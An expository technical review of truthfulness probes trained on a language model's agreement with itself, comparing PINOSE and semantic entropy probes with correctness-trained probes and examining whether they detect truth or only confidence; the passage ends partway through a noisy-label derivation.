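# Truthfulness probes trained on a language model's agreement with itself

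## Probes, self-agreement and the four kinds of answer

A truthfulness probe is a small classifier that reads a large language model's internal activations and predicts whether the model's answer is true. Researchers build probes because language models state falsehoods as fluently as facts, which makes it hard to judge an answer by its wording. The standard way to train a probe is to label a model's answers by comparing them with known correct answers, then fit the classifier to those labels. Another method needs no known answers. The model answers the same question several times, and answers that agree with each other are labeled true. A probe trained on these labels may learn to detect either truth or the model's confidence, which are hard to tell apart because models tend to be more confident when they are right.

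### Hidden states, probes and AUROC

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a vector called the hidden state for each token. In the models most of this research uses, this vector is a list of a few thousand numbers.

The word "probe" goes back to *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, in which Alain and Bengio (2016) fitted a simple classifier to each layer of image-recognition networks. They compared their probes to thermometers at many points in a system, because a probe measures the network without changing it. For a yes-or-no property, the usual probe computes σ(w·h + b), where h is the hidden state, w holds one weight for each number in h, b is a constant, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w and b to make the outputs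 match the labels as closely as possible, while the language model stays fixed.

Everything the probe learns about its target comes from those labels. Belinkov (2021) stresses in *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method, that a successful probe shows a correlation between the hidden states and a property, but doesn't show whether the model uses that information to produce its output. A probe could also score well by detecting length if every correct answer in the training set happened to be short, and its score wouldn't reveal this.

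The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a detector ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one. Suppose three correct answers score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two wrong answers score 0.6 and 0.2. There are six pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. The detector ranks the correct answer higher in five of them, so its AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A perfect detector gets 1 and guessing gets 0.5. A detector below 0.5 tends to rank wrong answers above correct ones. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving all five would not change it.

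An answer has a hidden state for each layer and token, and a probe's performance depends on which one it uses. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) trained probes on labels from known correct answers and tested them at different tokens. On trivia questions answered by the open model Mistral-7b-instruct, a probe at the last token of the response reached an AUROC of 0.71. A probe at the token containing the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut, reached 0.85.

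### Why look for labels that need no human

Collecting correct answers costs money, and for some questions nobody knows them. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) described the problem early, in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. A model trained to imitate people may reproduce their mistakes, and a model trained to get high ratings from people may produce errors the raters cannot spot. They tried to recover a model's knowledge, as distinct from its output, from its hidden states alone. Their signal was the logical rule that a statement and its negation cannot both be true.

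Human labels can be barely more accurate than chance. For *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) asked five people to look at pairs of blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and pick the man's. On the examples meant for training, the human labels were right 53.8% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. The labels were also perfectly consistent, so you couldn't tell from their consistency how inaccurate they were.

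A further difficulty is that some questions have no decisive answer, or none that the model can determine. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) test for this by mixing solutions to school mathematics problems with political value statements. A good method should give the correct solutions high truth scores, the wrong solutions low ones, and the value statements scores in between.

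### Sampling and semantic entropy

A model's agreement with itself is an attractive source of labels because measuring it takes only computing time. It depends on how the model chooses each token. The model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a sampling rule then picks one. A setting called temperature controls the rule. At temperature zero, the rule always picks the most likely token, so repeated runs should give the same answer and their agreement would be uninformative. At temperature 1, it samples tokens using the model's own probabilities. Between zero and 1, it raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to sum to one before sampling.

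Agreement therefore depends on the sampling settings as well as on the model. Suppose a question has two possible one-token answers, to which the model gives probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. At temperature 1, all ten of ten samples give the more likely answer about 11% of the time. At temperature 0.5, the probabilities become roughly 0.94 and 0.06, and all ten samples give that answer about 55% of the time, even though the model itself is unchanged.

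The labels assume that a model repeats the same answer when it knows it and varies its answer when it guesses. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (Kossen, Han and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with the capital of France. A model that knows will answer Paris, Paris, Paris, while one that does not may answer Naples, Rome, Berlin. "Knows" here means that training has put most of the probability on one meaning. The same assumption supports self-consistency, a technique for improving answers by sampling many chains of reasoning and taking the majority result. According to *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026), this technique needs tens of generations per question.

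Counting agreement takes some care, since "Paris" and "It's Paris" differ as strings and mean the same. The standard solution is semantic entropy, which Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, compute as follows:

1. Sample several answers to the question, typically ten.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each entails the other. Another language model judges the entailment.
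3. Take the share p of the samples that falls in each group and compute the entropy, H = −Σ p ln p.

Suppose ten answers split by meaning into groups of 7, 2 and 1. The shares are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and their terms in the sum are about 0.25, 0.32 and 0.23, which add up to 0.80 nats (the unit of entropy under natural logarithms). Ten answers with ten different meanings would give ln 10, about 2.30, the most that ten samples allow. Ten answers with one meaning give 0 whether the answer is right or wrong, because the formula has no term for correctness.

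Grouping can also go wrong. Farquhar and colleagues describe a question about the launch date of a satellite television service, for which some samples gave the full date and others only the year. The full date entails the year but not vice versa, so the method made two groups and flagged the question as uncertain, even though the answer was correct.

Self-agreement is how far the repeated answers to one question have the same meaning, and semantic entropy is one measure of it. A simpler measure is the share of answers in the largest group, which is 0.7 in the example. A split of 7 and 3 has the same largest share as the example's split of 7, 2 and 1, but its entropy is 0.61 rather than 0.80. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes confidence, the chance that one specific answer is correct, from uncertainty, the spread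 over all possible answers. Semantic entropy has one value for the whole question, so it can't be used to choose between the three candidate answers in the example.

Semantic entropy detects mistakes fairly well. Farquhar and colleagues report an average AUROC of 0.790 over 30 combinations of task and model. They aim to detect "confabulations", errors that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed, as when a model names the target of the cancer drug sotorasib correctly in one run and incorrectly in the next. They distinguish these from cases where a model is consistently wrong because its training data contained a common misconception, and they state that the method does not guarantee factuality.

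Measuring self-agreement takes five to ten samples per question, which means five to ten times the computation. The practical reason to use a probe is to avoid repeating this sampling for every new question. A researcher can sample once, on a training set, and turn the self-agreement into agreement labels, where high agreement counts as true and low agreement as false. A probe fitted to these labels then needs only one hidden state. PINOSE and the semantic entropy probes of Kossen and colleagues both follow this general plan. A probe fitted this way is an agreement-trained probe, whereas a correctness-trained probe uses labels from known answers.

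### Calibration

One explanation for why agreement should track truth, offered by Kossen and colleagues, is that language models have calibrated uncertainty. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers given with 80% confidence are correct 80% of the time, and likewise for every other level (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024, *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models*).

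Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, tested calibration using self-agreement as the measure of confidence. They sampled 50 answers per question, grouped them by meaning, and took the share of the largest group. If a model is calibrated, the leading answer should be right 70% of the time on questions where that share is 70%. Base models, which have only learned to predict text, came close to this when they answered without writing out their reasoning first. The proposed explanation is that if a base model put 70% of its probability on answers that were right only 60% of the time, it could lower its prediction error by shifting some probability away from them, and training tends to find such easy improvements.

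This does support agreement labels, but only on average. If the leading answer has a 95% share on each of 1,000 questions, perfect calibration requires 950 of those answers to be right and 50 to be wrong, but it doesn't determine which 50. The wrong answers could all be in one subject, where the model would be wrong every time with the same 95% share as elsewhere. Ten samples per question would not expose them, because at a 95% share all ten agree about 60% of the time, so about 30 of the 50 wrong answers would be unanimous and labeled "true". Only a share of exactly 100% in a perfectly calibrated model would guarantee a correct answer, and no finite number of samples can establish that share.

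Actual models are further from the ideal. Nakkiran and colleagues found that models with additional training as assistants, the kind most people use, are often miscalibrated and typically overconfident. This means their answers agree with each other more often than they are correct.

Li and colleagues note in their survey that calibration also differs from the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. A model that is right on 60% of questions and reports 60% confidence on every one is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5, no better than chance.

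### The four kinds of answer

Crossing confidence with correctness gives four cases. "Confident" means here that the sampled answers agree.

| | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Confident** | The model repeats a right answer. The agreement label is "true", and it is accurate. | The model repeats a wrong answer. The agreement label is "true", and it is mistaken. |
| **Unsure** | The answers vary and this one is right. The agreement label is "false", and it is mistaken. | The answers vary and this one is wrong. The agreement label is "false", and it is accurate. |

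Researchers choose where to draw the line between the rows. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, count a wrong answer as a consistent error only if 15 samples and the temperature-zero answer all mean the same. By their counts, such errors do not become rarer as models get larger. Orgad and colleagues use a looser definition, calling a model consistently incorrect on a question if the same wrong answer makes up at least half of 30 samples. A wrong answer given in 70% of samples would be consistent only under the looser definition.

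Nakkiran and colleagues found many answers that were unsure but correct. When base models wrote out their reasoning on school mathematics problems, the most common answer was almost always right but made up only a weak plurality of the samples. A label that requires strong agreement would mark many of those correct answers false.

A detector of truth and a detector of confidence both score confident correct answers high and unsure wrong answers low. If a test set consists mostly of these two kinds of answer, a high AUROC doesn't show whether the detector measures truth or confidence. Suppose a set holds 100 correct answers, all confident, and 100 wrong answers, of which 80 are unsure and 20 confident. A detector that measures only confidence ranks the correct answer above the wrong one in 80% of pairs and ties on the rest. Ties count half, so it gets a high AUROC of 0.90. If the wrong answers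 include only the 20 confident ones, its AUROC falls to 0.5.

### Correct, endorsed, repeated

So far "confident" has meant that a model repeats its answer, but another way to measure confidence is to ask the model whether its answer is correct. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) does this in a separate step after the answer, with the question "Do you believe the answer above is correct?" The model's yes or no is its self-judgement. In the paper's illustration, a model calculates 14 × 14 as 197 instead of 196, then puts a probability of 0.86 on "Yes". This is a conflict case, meaning that the self-judgement is wrong. Conflict cases also occur when a model gives a right answer and then judges it incorrect.

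The word "truth" can thus cover three questions about an answer: whether it is correct, whether the model endorses it, and whether the model repeats it. Lu's data show that endorsement and repetition differ, since a model can firmly judge an answer right or wrong without reliably giving that answer. Lu sampled eight answers per question and kept only questions with at least one right and one wrong answer, so the model's answers varied on every question. The main analysis then kept only answers on which the self-judgement was strong, with a probability of "Yes" of at least 0.7 or at most 0.3. This left between 362 and 2,775 questions for each pairing of model and subject.

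A model can also repeat and endorse an answer where correctness is undefined. For example, it may express the same view of a political value statement in every sample and answer "Yes" when asked whether that view is correct. The agreement label would then be "true", even though no answer key exists for the statement.

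## Benchmark results for probes trained on self-agreement

Two methods published in 2024, PINOSE and semantic entropy probes, established the practice of training truthfulness probes on a model's agreement with itself. Neither needs an answer key for training, but both matched or beat probes trained on correctness labels in most tests in the papers that introduced them. Later comparisons with tighter controls have been less favorable, and even the good scores don't establish what the probes detect.

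### PINOSE

Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Transferable and Efficient Non-Factual Content Detection via Probe Training*, wanted to avoid the cost of repeated sampling and also to fix a weakness of probes trained on human labels, which did poorly on unfamiliar kinds of text. In PINOSE, a single open model, Llama2-7B, does all the work:

1. The researchers write a set of seed questions. The model sees five of them and writes a sixth. New questions join the pool, so later prompts mix old and new ones.
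2. The model gives nine responses to each question at temperature 1. Each prompt uses one of five instructions, picked at random, such as a request for a one-sentence answer.
3. The model compares each response with the other eight and judges each pair "consistent", "neutral" or "non-consistent". It does this in seven rounds, and in each round it sees three worked examples drawn at random from a set of 16.
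4. A majority vote over the seven rounds decides each pair. A second majority vote, over the eight pairs, decides whether the response gets the label "true" or "false". Neutral judgements count as abstentions, and the method drops any case in which no verdict wins more than half of the votes.
5. The model processes the question and the response together. The probe, a network with two layers, takes the hidden state of the response's last token at the middle layer (the 16th of 32) and learns to predict the label from 20,000 such examples.

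The paper defines *k* as the number of responses and *N* as the number of review rounds, but swaps the two symbols in its settings, where *N* is 9 and *k* is 7. A later experiment varies the responses up to nine and the rounds up to seven, which shows that steps 2 and 3 use nine responses and seven rounds.

If the model judges every pair correctly and never abstains, the method labels a response "true" only when at least five of the other eight responses agree with it, so its answer must appear at least six times among the nine. If an answer appears exactly five times, each response that gives it agrees with four others and disagrees with four, and the method drops those responses. If no answer appears at least five times, the method labels every response to that question "false", including any correct ones.

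Zhang and colleagues tested the probe on 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA, WebQuestions (WebQ), and Natural Questions (NQ), which consists of real search queries. Llama2-7B answered the questions, and human annotators checked its answers against the known ones. Between 47% and 58% were correct. A fourth test set, True-False, contains single statements without questions. The main baselines were SAPLMA, an earlier probe trained on correctness labels, and SelfCheckGPT, which uses no probe but samples nine responses to every test question and checks them against the answer.

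| AUROC | NQ | TriviaQA | WebQ | True-False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PINOSE | 0.804 | 0.839 | 0.833 | 0.866 |
| SAPLMA | 0.697 | 0.693 | 0.756 | 0.902 |
| SelfCheckGPT (best version) | 0.774 | 0.769 | 0.774 | not applicable |

On questions, PINOSE's AUROC was 8 to 15 points higher than SAPLMA's and 3 to 7 points higher than SelfCheckGPT's, where a point is 0.01. On statements, SAPLMA led by almost 4 points. PINOSE was also about a hundred times faster than SelfCheckGPT, taking 0.024 seconds per answer compared with 2 to 2.5 seconds.

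The probe's score depended a good deal on which hidden state it used. On NQ, it scored 0.804 with the middle layer, 0.764 with the last and 0.520 with the first, which is barely better than guessing. Averaging over all tokens instead of using only the last one gave 0.771.

### Semantic entropy probes

Kossen and colleagues published their method two months after PINOSE. It uses semantic entropy, the measure of spread over meanings described above, and a simpler classifier:

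1. The model answers a question once by always choosing the most likely token. The researchers store a hidden state from this run, either at the last token of the question, before the model has written anything, or at the last token of the answer.
2. The model answers the same question ten more times at temperature 1, and the researchers compute the semantic entropy of these ten answers.
3. A threshold turns the entropies into two classes, high and low.
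4. Logistic regression, the σ(w·h + b) classifier, learns to predict the class from the stored hidden state.

Step 3 chooses the threshold that makes the entropies within each class as similar as possible. For each candidate threshold, the method adds up the squared distance of every question's entropy from its class mean, then keeps the threshold with the smallest total. Suppose six questions have entropies of 0, 0, 0.3, 1.5, 1.8 and 2.1. A cut between 0.3 and 1.5 gives class means of 0.1 and 1.8 and a total of 0.06 + 0.18 = 0.24. A cut between 0 and 0.3 gives a total of about 1.87, and a cut between 1.5 and 1.8 gives about 1.58, so the method cuts between 0.3 and 1.5. A question could easily fall in the low-entropy class even if one of its ten sampled answers differs from the other nine, since its entropy would be about 0.33.

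Kossen and colleagues trained entropy probes and correctness-trained probes for five models with between 3.8 and 70 billion parameters. The questions came from TriviaQA, NQ, the reading-comprehension dataset SQuAD and the biomedical dataset BioASQ. One model gave both short and sentence-length answers, which made six settings. When the training and test questions came from the same dataset, the two kinds of probe performed about equally. The entropy probes did better in three settings and worse in three, with average differences between -2.0 and +2.8 points. The standard error in one setting was 7.5 points, so these differences don't show which kind is better.

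The probes differed more on unseen tasks, where each was trained on one dataset and tested on the other three. The entropy probes scored higher in all six settings, by 2.2 to 10.5 points. They still scored below semantic entropy itself, which requires generating ten extra answers per question.

Kossen and colleagues also ran an intervention to check that the probe had learned entropy rather than something correlated with it. TriviaQA comes with background passages that researchers normally leave out because they make the questions too easy to answer. When Kossen and colleagues put these passages before the questions, the accuracy of Llama-2-7B rose from 26% to 78% and its mean semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predicted probability of high entropy, which had clustered around 0.9, also fell, even though the probe had not been trained on any questions with passages.

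This is decent evidence that the probe follows entropy outside its training conditions. It doesn't show whether the probe follows truth or confidence, because the passages raised both accuracy and confidence, and a detector of either would have moved in the same direction. Passages containing a wrong answer could separate the two, since they might make the model more confident and less accurate. The model's accuracy without a passage is also oddly low in this experiment. It answers 26% of TriviaQA questions correctly here, against 64.8% elsewhere in the paper, so the setup must have differed in some way that made the model much worse at the task.

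### One label per response or one per question

PINOSE labels each response separately, while a semantic entropy probe uses one label for the whole question, so the two methods make different mistakes.

The 1904 Olympic Games took place in St. Louis. Suppose a model, asked for the city, answers Chicago six times, St. Louis twice and Paris once. PINOSE labels the six Chicago responses "true" because they are the majority and the other three "false", so eight of the nine labels are wrong. The semantic entropy of the responses is 0.85. If the threshold is below that, the question goes into the high-entropy class, and the model's main answer, presumably Chicago, is correctly classed as unreliable.

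Swapping the first two cities gives St. Louis six responses and Chicago two, which makes all nine of PINOSE's labels correct. The entropy is still 0.85 because it depends only on the sizes of the groups, so a correct main answer counts as unreliable. If all nine responses are Chicago, both methods wrongly treat the answer as true.

Labels for a whole question also let a probe make predictions without using the answer. Kossen and colleagues found that they could predict entropy from the last token of the question nearly as well as from the end of the answer. A probe at that position can't distinguish a right answer from a wrong one to the same question, because its input is identical in both cases. At best it can predict whether the model is likely to get the question right, which is enough for a high score on the usual benchmarks because they contain one answer per question.

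*Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026) reports tests of three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on datasets that supply a true and a false answer to each prompt. Linear probes trained on correctness scored between 0.904 and 1.000, while detectors that sample the model's own answers and measure how much they vary never exceeded 0.541. Aiersilan attributes the detectors' low scores to the test's design, not to a general weakness of sampling. The samples depend only on the question, so they can't indicate which supplied answer is true. Semantic entropy was not among the sampling detectors tested, but it also depends only on the question and would face the same problem. PINOSE's labels do differ between responses to the same question, so its probe has some reason to use the response.

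### Statements and questions

PINOSE and SAPLMA differed in the amount and kind of text they trained on as well as in their labels, though Zhang and colleagues present PINOSE's lead partly as evidence for agreement labels over human ones. SAPLMA trained on 5,000 standalone statements from True-False, while PINOSE trained on 20,000 pairs of question and response. Each probe did better on the kind of text it had trained on, PINOSE on the three datasets of questions and responses and SAPLMA on the one dataset of statements.

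In another experiment in the same paper, Zhang and colleagues trained versions of PINOSE on questions from different sources. For each test set, 1,000 questions from the same dataset's training portion gave better results than 5,000 from the other two datasets. Questions that the model had invented could also outperform the 1,000 matching ones, but it took roughly 6,000 of them on NQ, 10,000 on TriviaQA and 3,000 on WebQ. All three datasets consist of short factual questions, and the difference between statements and questions is presumably larger than the differences among these datasets.

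*The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (Lee, Seo and Lim, 2026) reports a small experiment on how much detection can worsen when the source of the answers changes. It used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. A correctness-trained probe reached an AUROC of 0.943 on answers supplied by the benchmark. Lee, Seo and Lim then took the difference between the average hidden states of the false and true answers and used it as a direction to classify answers the model had written itself. The AUROC fell to 0.477, slightly worse than guessing. The equivalent direction for the model's own answers was almost perpendicular to the first, with a cosine of −0.095. Both conditions used the same model, the same benchmark and correctness labels, so changing the source of the answers was enough to make the detector fail.

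SAPLMA did better than that, scoring about 0.7 on questions. Still, a change in the type of input can lower scores by far more than the 8 to 15 points between SAPLMA and PINOSE, so that gap doesn't show that agreement labels are better than correctness labels. Testing that would require training the same classifier twice on the same questions and responses, changing only the labels.

### The lead on unseen tasks

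Kossen and colleagues came much closer to such a test, using the same questions, number of examples and type of classifier for both probes. However, for each type of probe and each model, they chose the five adjacent layers that worked best on familiar data, and the two probes' layers were sometimes far apart. For Mistral-7B, the entropy probe used layers 28 to 32 and the correctness-trained probe used layers 12 to 16. The entropy probe's lead was also largest for this model, at 10.5 points. The layers that work best on familiar data may not transfer best, so some of that lead could come from the choice of layers rather than the labels.

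Differences in layers probably don't explain all of the entropy probe's lead, though. For Llama-2-70B, the two probes shared four of their five layers when the answers were short and three when they were full sentences. The entropy probe still led by 7.9 points with one answer length and 2.2 with the other. Its lead on unseen tasks is probably real, at least for these models and datasets.

Entropy probes' lead on new datasets may owe as much to the weakness of correctness-trained probes as to any strength of their own. *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* (2026) reports that a probe on hidden states loses 0.299 AUROC when it moves from the dataset it was trained on to another, so a probe that loses somewhat less will have a clear lead. Kossen and colleagues suggest that a correctness-trained probe may learn that the model is good at, for example, geography questions, which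 helps on one dataset but is useless on the next. Consistent with this, Lee and colleagues found that the directions separating true from false answers were nearly perpendicular between their three datasets, with an average cosine of about 0.12.

Kossen and colleagues' other explanation is that entropy is a property of the model, whereas correctness depends on the world and on how well the answer key matches it. Their data fit this explanation. On familiar questions, hidden states predicted entropy with an AUROC of between 0.7 and 0.95, depending on the model and dataset, and they generally predicted entropy better than accuracy. This supports using the probe as a substitute for semantic entropy that needs less compute, but it weakens the case that the probe detects truth, since it implies that the probe transfers well because its target is the model's own uncertainty.

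BioASQ is the only one of the four datasets with many yes/no questions. The answers to a yes/no question have only two likely meanings, so its entropy can hardly exceed ln 2, or about 0.69, while the entropy of an open question can reach 2.30 with ten samples. A probe can therefore predict low entropy just by recognizing a yes/no question. Kossen and colleagues suspect that this shortcut explains why Llama-2-7B's scores for predicting entropy on BioASQ were very high even in early layers. Yes/no questions can also get misleading labels. If a model answers "yes" five times and "no" five times, its answers are split as evenly as possible, but a threshold of 1, for example, still puts the question in the low-entropy class, where answers are treated as more trustworthy.

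The entropy probe's lead on unseen tasks was also particularly large on BioASQ. The shortcut is a less obvious explanation there, because those probes had trained on datasets with few yes/no questions and had little opportunity to learn it. But BioASQ is a poor dataset for comparing the two kinds of label, because entropy on it depends so heavily on the form of the question.

### Later comparisons of the labels

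Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, repeated the comparison with newer models. They used four, of 3 to 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral families. Both probes took the hidden state at the last token of the question, and both were logistic regressions with the same settings. Cross-validation on the training questions chose one layer for each. The main difference was the label: correctness for one probe and, for the other, whether the semantic entropy of ten samples lay above or below the median. All tests used questions from the same dataset as the training. The averages over the four models were:

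| AUROC | Entropy probe | Correctness-trained probe | Semantic entropy from ten samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.745 | 0.801 | 0.826 |
| BioASQ | 0.723 | 0.721 | 0.760 |
| MedicalQA | 0.610 | 0.659 | 0.702 |

The correctness-trained probe scored about 5 points higher than the agreement-trained probe on two datasets and about the same on the third. It scored higher in nine of the 12 pairings of model and dataset, and the three where it scored lower were all on BioASQ. Each test set had only about 150 questions, and the standard errors of the individual scores ranged from 2.5 to 6.3 points, so many of the individual comparisons could have gone the other way. Overall, agreement labels still compared less favorably with correctness labels than in Kossen and colleagues' results, where the two were nearly equal.

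The median threshold might explain part of the gap on MedicalQA, a set of difficult medical questions. It puts about half of the questions, those the model answers more confidently, in the low-entropy class, no matter how accurate the model is. These models answered only 17% to 23% of the questions correctly, so even if every correct answer were in the low-entropy class, more than half of the answers in that class would be wrong.

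Phillips and colleagues also combined the outputs of both probes using a further logistic regression. On TriviaQA, the combination beat each probe on its own for all four models. With Ministral 8B, the entropy probe scored 0.729, the correctness-trained probe 0.750 and the combination 0.788. This doesn't prove that the probes detect different things, because combining two noisy measurements of the same thing would also help. However, the rank correlation between the full semantic entropy and the correctness-trained probe was only moderate on this dataset, between 0.34 and 0.54.

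Cao, Kojima and colleagues (2026) report a newer result for unseen tasks in *Clustered Self-Assessment*. They trained logistic regressions on the hidden states of Qwen2.5-32B with three kinds of label: semantic entropy, correctness, and a score of their own. To compute that score, they sample several answers, group them by meaning, and turn the groups into a multiple-choice question with "None of the above" as an extra option. The score is the probability the model assigns to the option containing its original answer. It combines self-agreement, which determines the options, with self-judgement, which determines the choice among them. A wrong answer that the model gives every time gets a perfect agreement label, but it can get a low score under this method if the model assigns a high probability to "None of the above".

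As a detector on TriviaQA with eight extra samples, the score reached an AUROC of 0.940 for this model, much higher than the 0.844 for semantic entropy. The probe trained on the score matched the correctness-trained probe on TriviaQA and clearly beat both other probes when all three were applied to NQ. Someone who wants to avoid human labels can therefore do better than plain agreement.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the entropy probe. Cao and colleagues graded the probes by Brier score, the mean squared difference between a predicted probability and the outcome, coded as 1 or 0. But an entropy probe predicts the probability of high entropy, not the probability of an error. If 40% of questions fall in the high-entropy class but the model gets only 20% wrong, the probe's outputs will be too pessimistic as estimates of correctness. This worsens its Brier score even if it ranks the answers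 perfectly, but doesn't affect its AUROC, which depends only on ranking.

### Other automatic labels from 2025 and 2026

Several newer probes also learn from machine-generated labels, though these often come from something other than repeated answers. *Unsupervised Hallucination Detection by Inspecting Reasoning Processes* (2025) introduces IRIS, which asks the model to verify a statement and trains a probe on the hidden states from that verification. The labels come from the uncertainty of the model's own verdict, so IRIS is closer to self-judgement than self-agreement. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, IRIS beat the best other method without human labels by 3.2% on True-False, 7.0% on HaluEval2 and 10.2% on HELM in average accuracy.

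IRIS has done less well against probes trained on known answers. *HalluTracer* (Guo, Wu et al., 2026) compares IRIS and other methods with a detector that is trained on correctness labels and averages the outputs of probes at every layer. The detector had the highest AUROC in 23 of 24 combinations of six models and four benchmarks. Its advantage reflects more than the difference in labels, because it also combines layers in a new way, but the result still suggests that known answers are useful where they exist.

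Other projects use the technique to measure uncertainty, without claiming that it measures truth. *SEReDeEP* (2025) trains semantic entropy probes for models that look up documents before they answer. It uses two stronger models, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to group answers by meaning, and groups two answers together only if both models classify them as equivalent. This should reduce grouping errors, but it does not help with answers that agree but are wrong.

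*Beyond Tokens* (2026) trains a predictor on hidden states to estimate the total probability that a model gives to all wordings of one meaning. The predictor is meant to measure confidence, because its purpose is to speed up text generation by accepting a draft when its meaning is probable enough, even if its wording differs. Hidden states sorted by this probability fell into visibly distinct regions, which supports the view that they contain the model's degree of agreement with itself in an accessible form.

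*SpanUQ* (2026) trains a probe on automatically generated labels to estimate uncertainty for individual spans of text. To answer the objection that such a probe may only learn to copy its labels, the paper reports results from human judges. The judges found errors in 18.6% of all spans. Among the 40% of spans that the probe rated most certain, the error rate was 6.3%, compared with about 27% among the rest.

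This shows that the probe is useful, but it is weaker as an answer to the objection. The pipeline's labels agreed fairly well with the human judges, with a kappa of 0.618 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so a probe that copied them perfectly would also have lowered the error rate. A better argument in the same paper is that the probe can rank spans to which the pipeline gives identical scores. A probe that only copied the labels could order those spans only at random. But the probe might rank them by a finer measure of confidence without detecting truth.

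### What a pure confidence detector would score

A detector that measures only confidence can have a high AUROC over all answers together, as in the earlier example with 100 correct and 100 wrong answers. A probe that copied semantic entropy perfectly, with no information about truth beyond the spread of the samples, would score the same as semantic entropy. In the experiments of Phillips and colleagues, semantic entropy scored 0.826 on TriviaQA, while their entropy probe scored 0.745. The probe also scored lower than semantic entropy on the other two datasets, and Kossen and colleagues found the same shortfall with their probes. An imperfect detector of confidence would produce these results too, so they do not show that the probes detect truth.

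The objection that a probe has only learned to approximate agreement is weaker for PINOSE, because it beat SelfCheckGPT, a method that measures agreement directly. A probe that only approximated agreement might be expected to do worse than a direct measurement. Zhang and colleagues attribute PINOSE's advantage to its training on many kinds of inconsistency and to hidden states containing more information than the text of the responses.

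The probe may have outperformed SelfCheckGPT because SelfCheckGPT measures agreement poorly. SelfCheckGPT compares responses in a single round, while PINOSE's labels come from seven, and in the paper's tests, results improved with more rounds and more responses. The best version of SelfCheckGPT also used a small separate model to judge entailment. A probe trained on a better measure of agreement could therefore outperform SelfCheckGPT while still detecting only confidence. Running the full seven-round vote on the test questions and comparing it with the probe would test this explanation, but Zhang and colleagues compare the probe only with SelfCheckGPT and other existing methods.

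Another PINOSE experiment used the questions, responses and labels produced by Llama2-7B to train probes on the hidden states of two other models. On NQ, the probe for Llama2-13B scored 0.811 and the one for Mistral-7B scored 0.813, both slightly above the original probe's 0.804. On TriviaQA, they scored 0.838 and 0.868, compared with 0.839 for the original. Redoing the consistency checks with the new model made almost no difference.

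A probe can therefore be trained on one model's hidden states using labels from another model's agreement with itself, so whatever it detects can't be wholly specific to the model that produced the labels. It might detect truth, but it might equally detect how well known a fact is, since the same questions tend to be easy or hard for models trained on similar text. Either kind of probe would get the same scores on a benchmark where the well-known answers are mostly the correct ones.

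Entropy probes can fall short when a system needs a very low error rate. Phillips and colleagues examined systems that decline to answer unless a detector's score is good enough. For Ministral 8B on BioASQ, the entropy probe had a higher AUROC than the correctness-trained probe (0.798 against 0.759). Yet the entropy-based methods could not bring the error rate below 15% without declining nearly every question, because some of the wrong answers were among those with the lowest entropy. Adding the correctness-trained probe let the system reach a lower error rate.

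## What a probe learns from agreement labels: the mathematics

Benchmark scores don't show whether an agreement-trained probe detects truth or confidence, but the training procedure provides part of the answer. Training pushes the probe's output toward the probability that an answer is labeled "true", given its hidden state. Under certain conditions, this probability ranks answers in the same order as their probability of being correct. Two such conditions are easy to derive, and they imply very different things about whether the probe has found truth.

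### The target of training

For a given answer, let T be 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Let Z be 1 if its agreement label is "true" and 0 if the label is "false", and let h be its hidden state. A probe turns h into a number p between 0 and 1. It is usually trained to minimize the cross-entropy loss, which is −ln p when Z = 1 and −ln(1 − p) when Z = 0. The probes of Kossen and colleagues work this way too, but they predict high entropy, so their output corresponds to 1 − p.

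Suppose many answers have practically the same hidden state, and a share q of them has Z = 1. The probe must give them all the same p, so its average loss on them is

L(p) = −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p).

The derivative, −q/p + (1 − q)/(1 − p), is zero only at p = q, which is the minimum because L curves upward everywhere. If q is 0.8, an output of 0.8 gives an average loss of 0.50, while 0.6 gives 0.59 and 0.95 gives 0.64. The best output is still 0.8 even if only half of these answers are correct, because T does not appear in the loss.

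With enough data and a flexible enough probe, the output of an agreement-trained probe tends toward P(Z=1 | h), the probability of the label "true" given the hidden state. The output of a correctness-trained probe tends toward P(T=1 | h). No score computed from h can have a higher AUROC for truth than P(T=1 | h), but an agreement-trained probe can match it if P(Z=1 | h) ranks answers in the same order.

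The two probabilities are linked by a formula that Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, state for noisy labels in general. Among answers with hidden state h, let u(h) be the share of correct ones labeled "true" and v(h) the share of wrong ones labeled "true". Then

P(Z=1 | h) = v(h) + [u(h) − v(h)] · P(T=1 | h).

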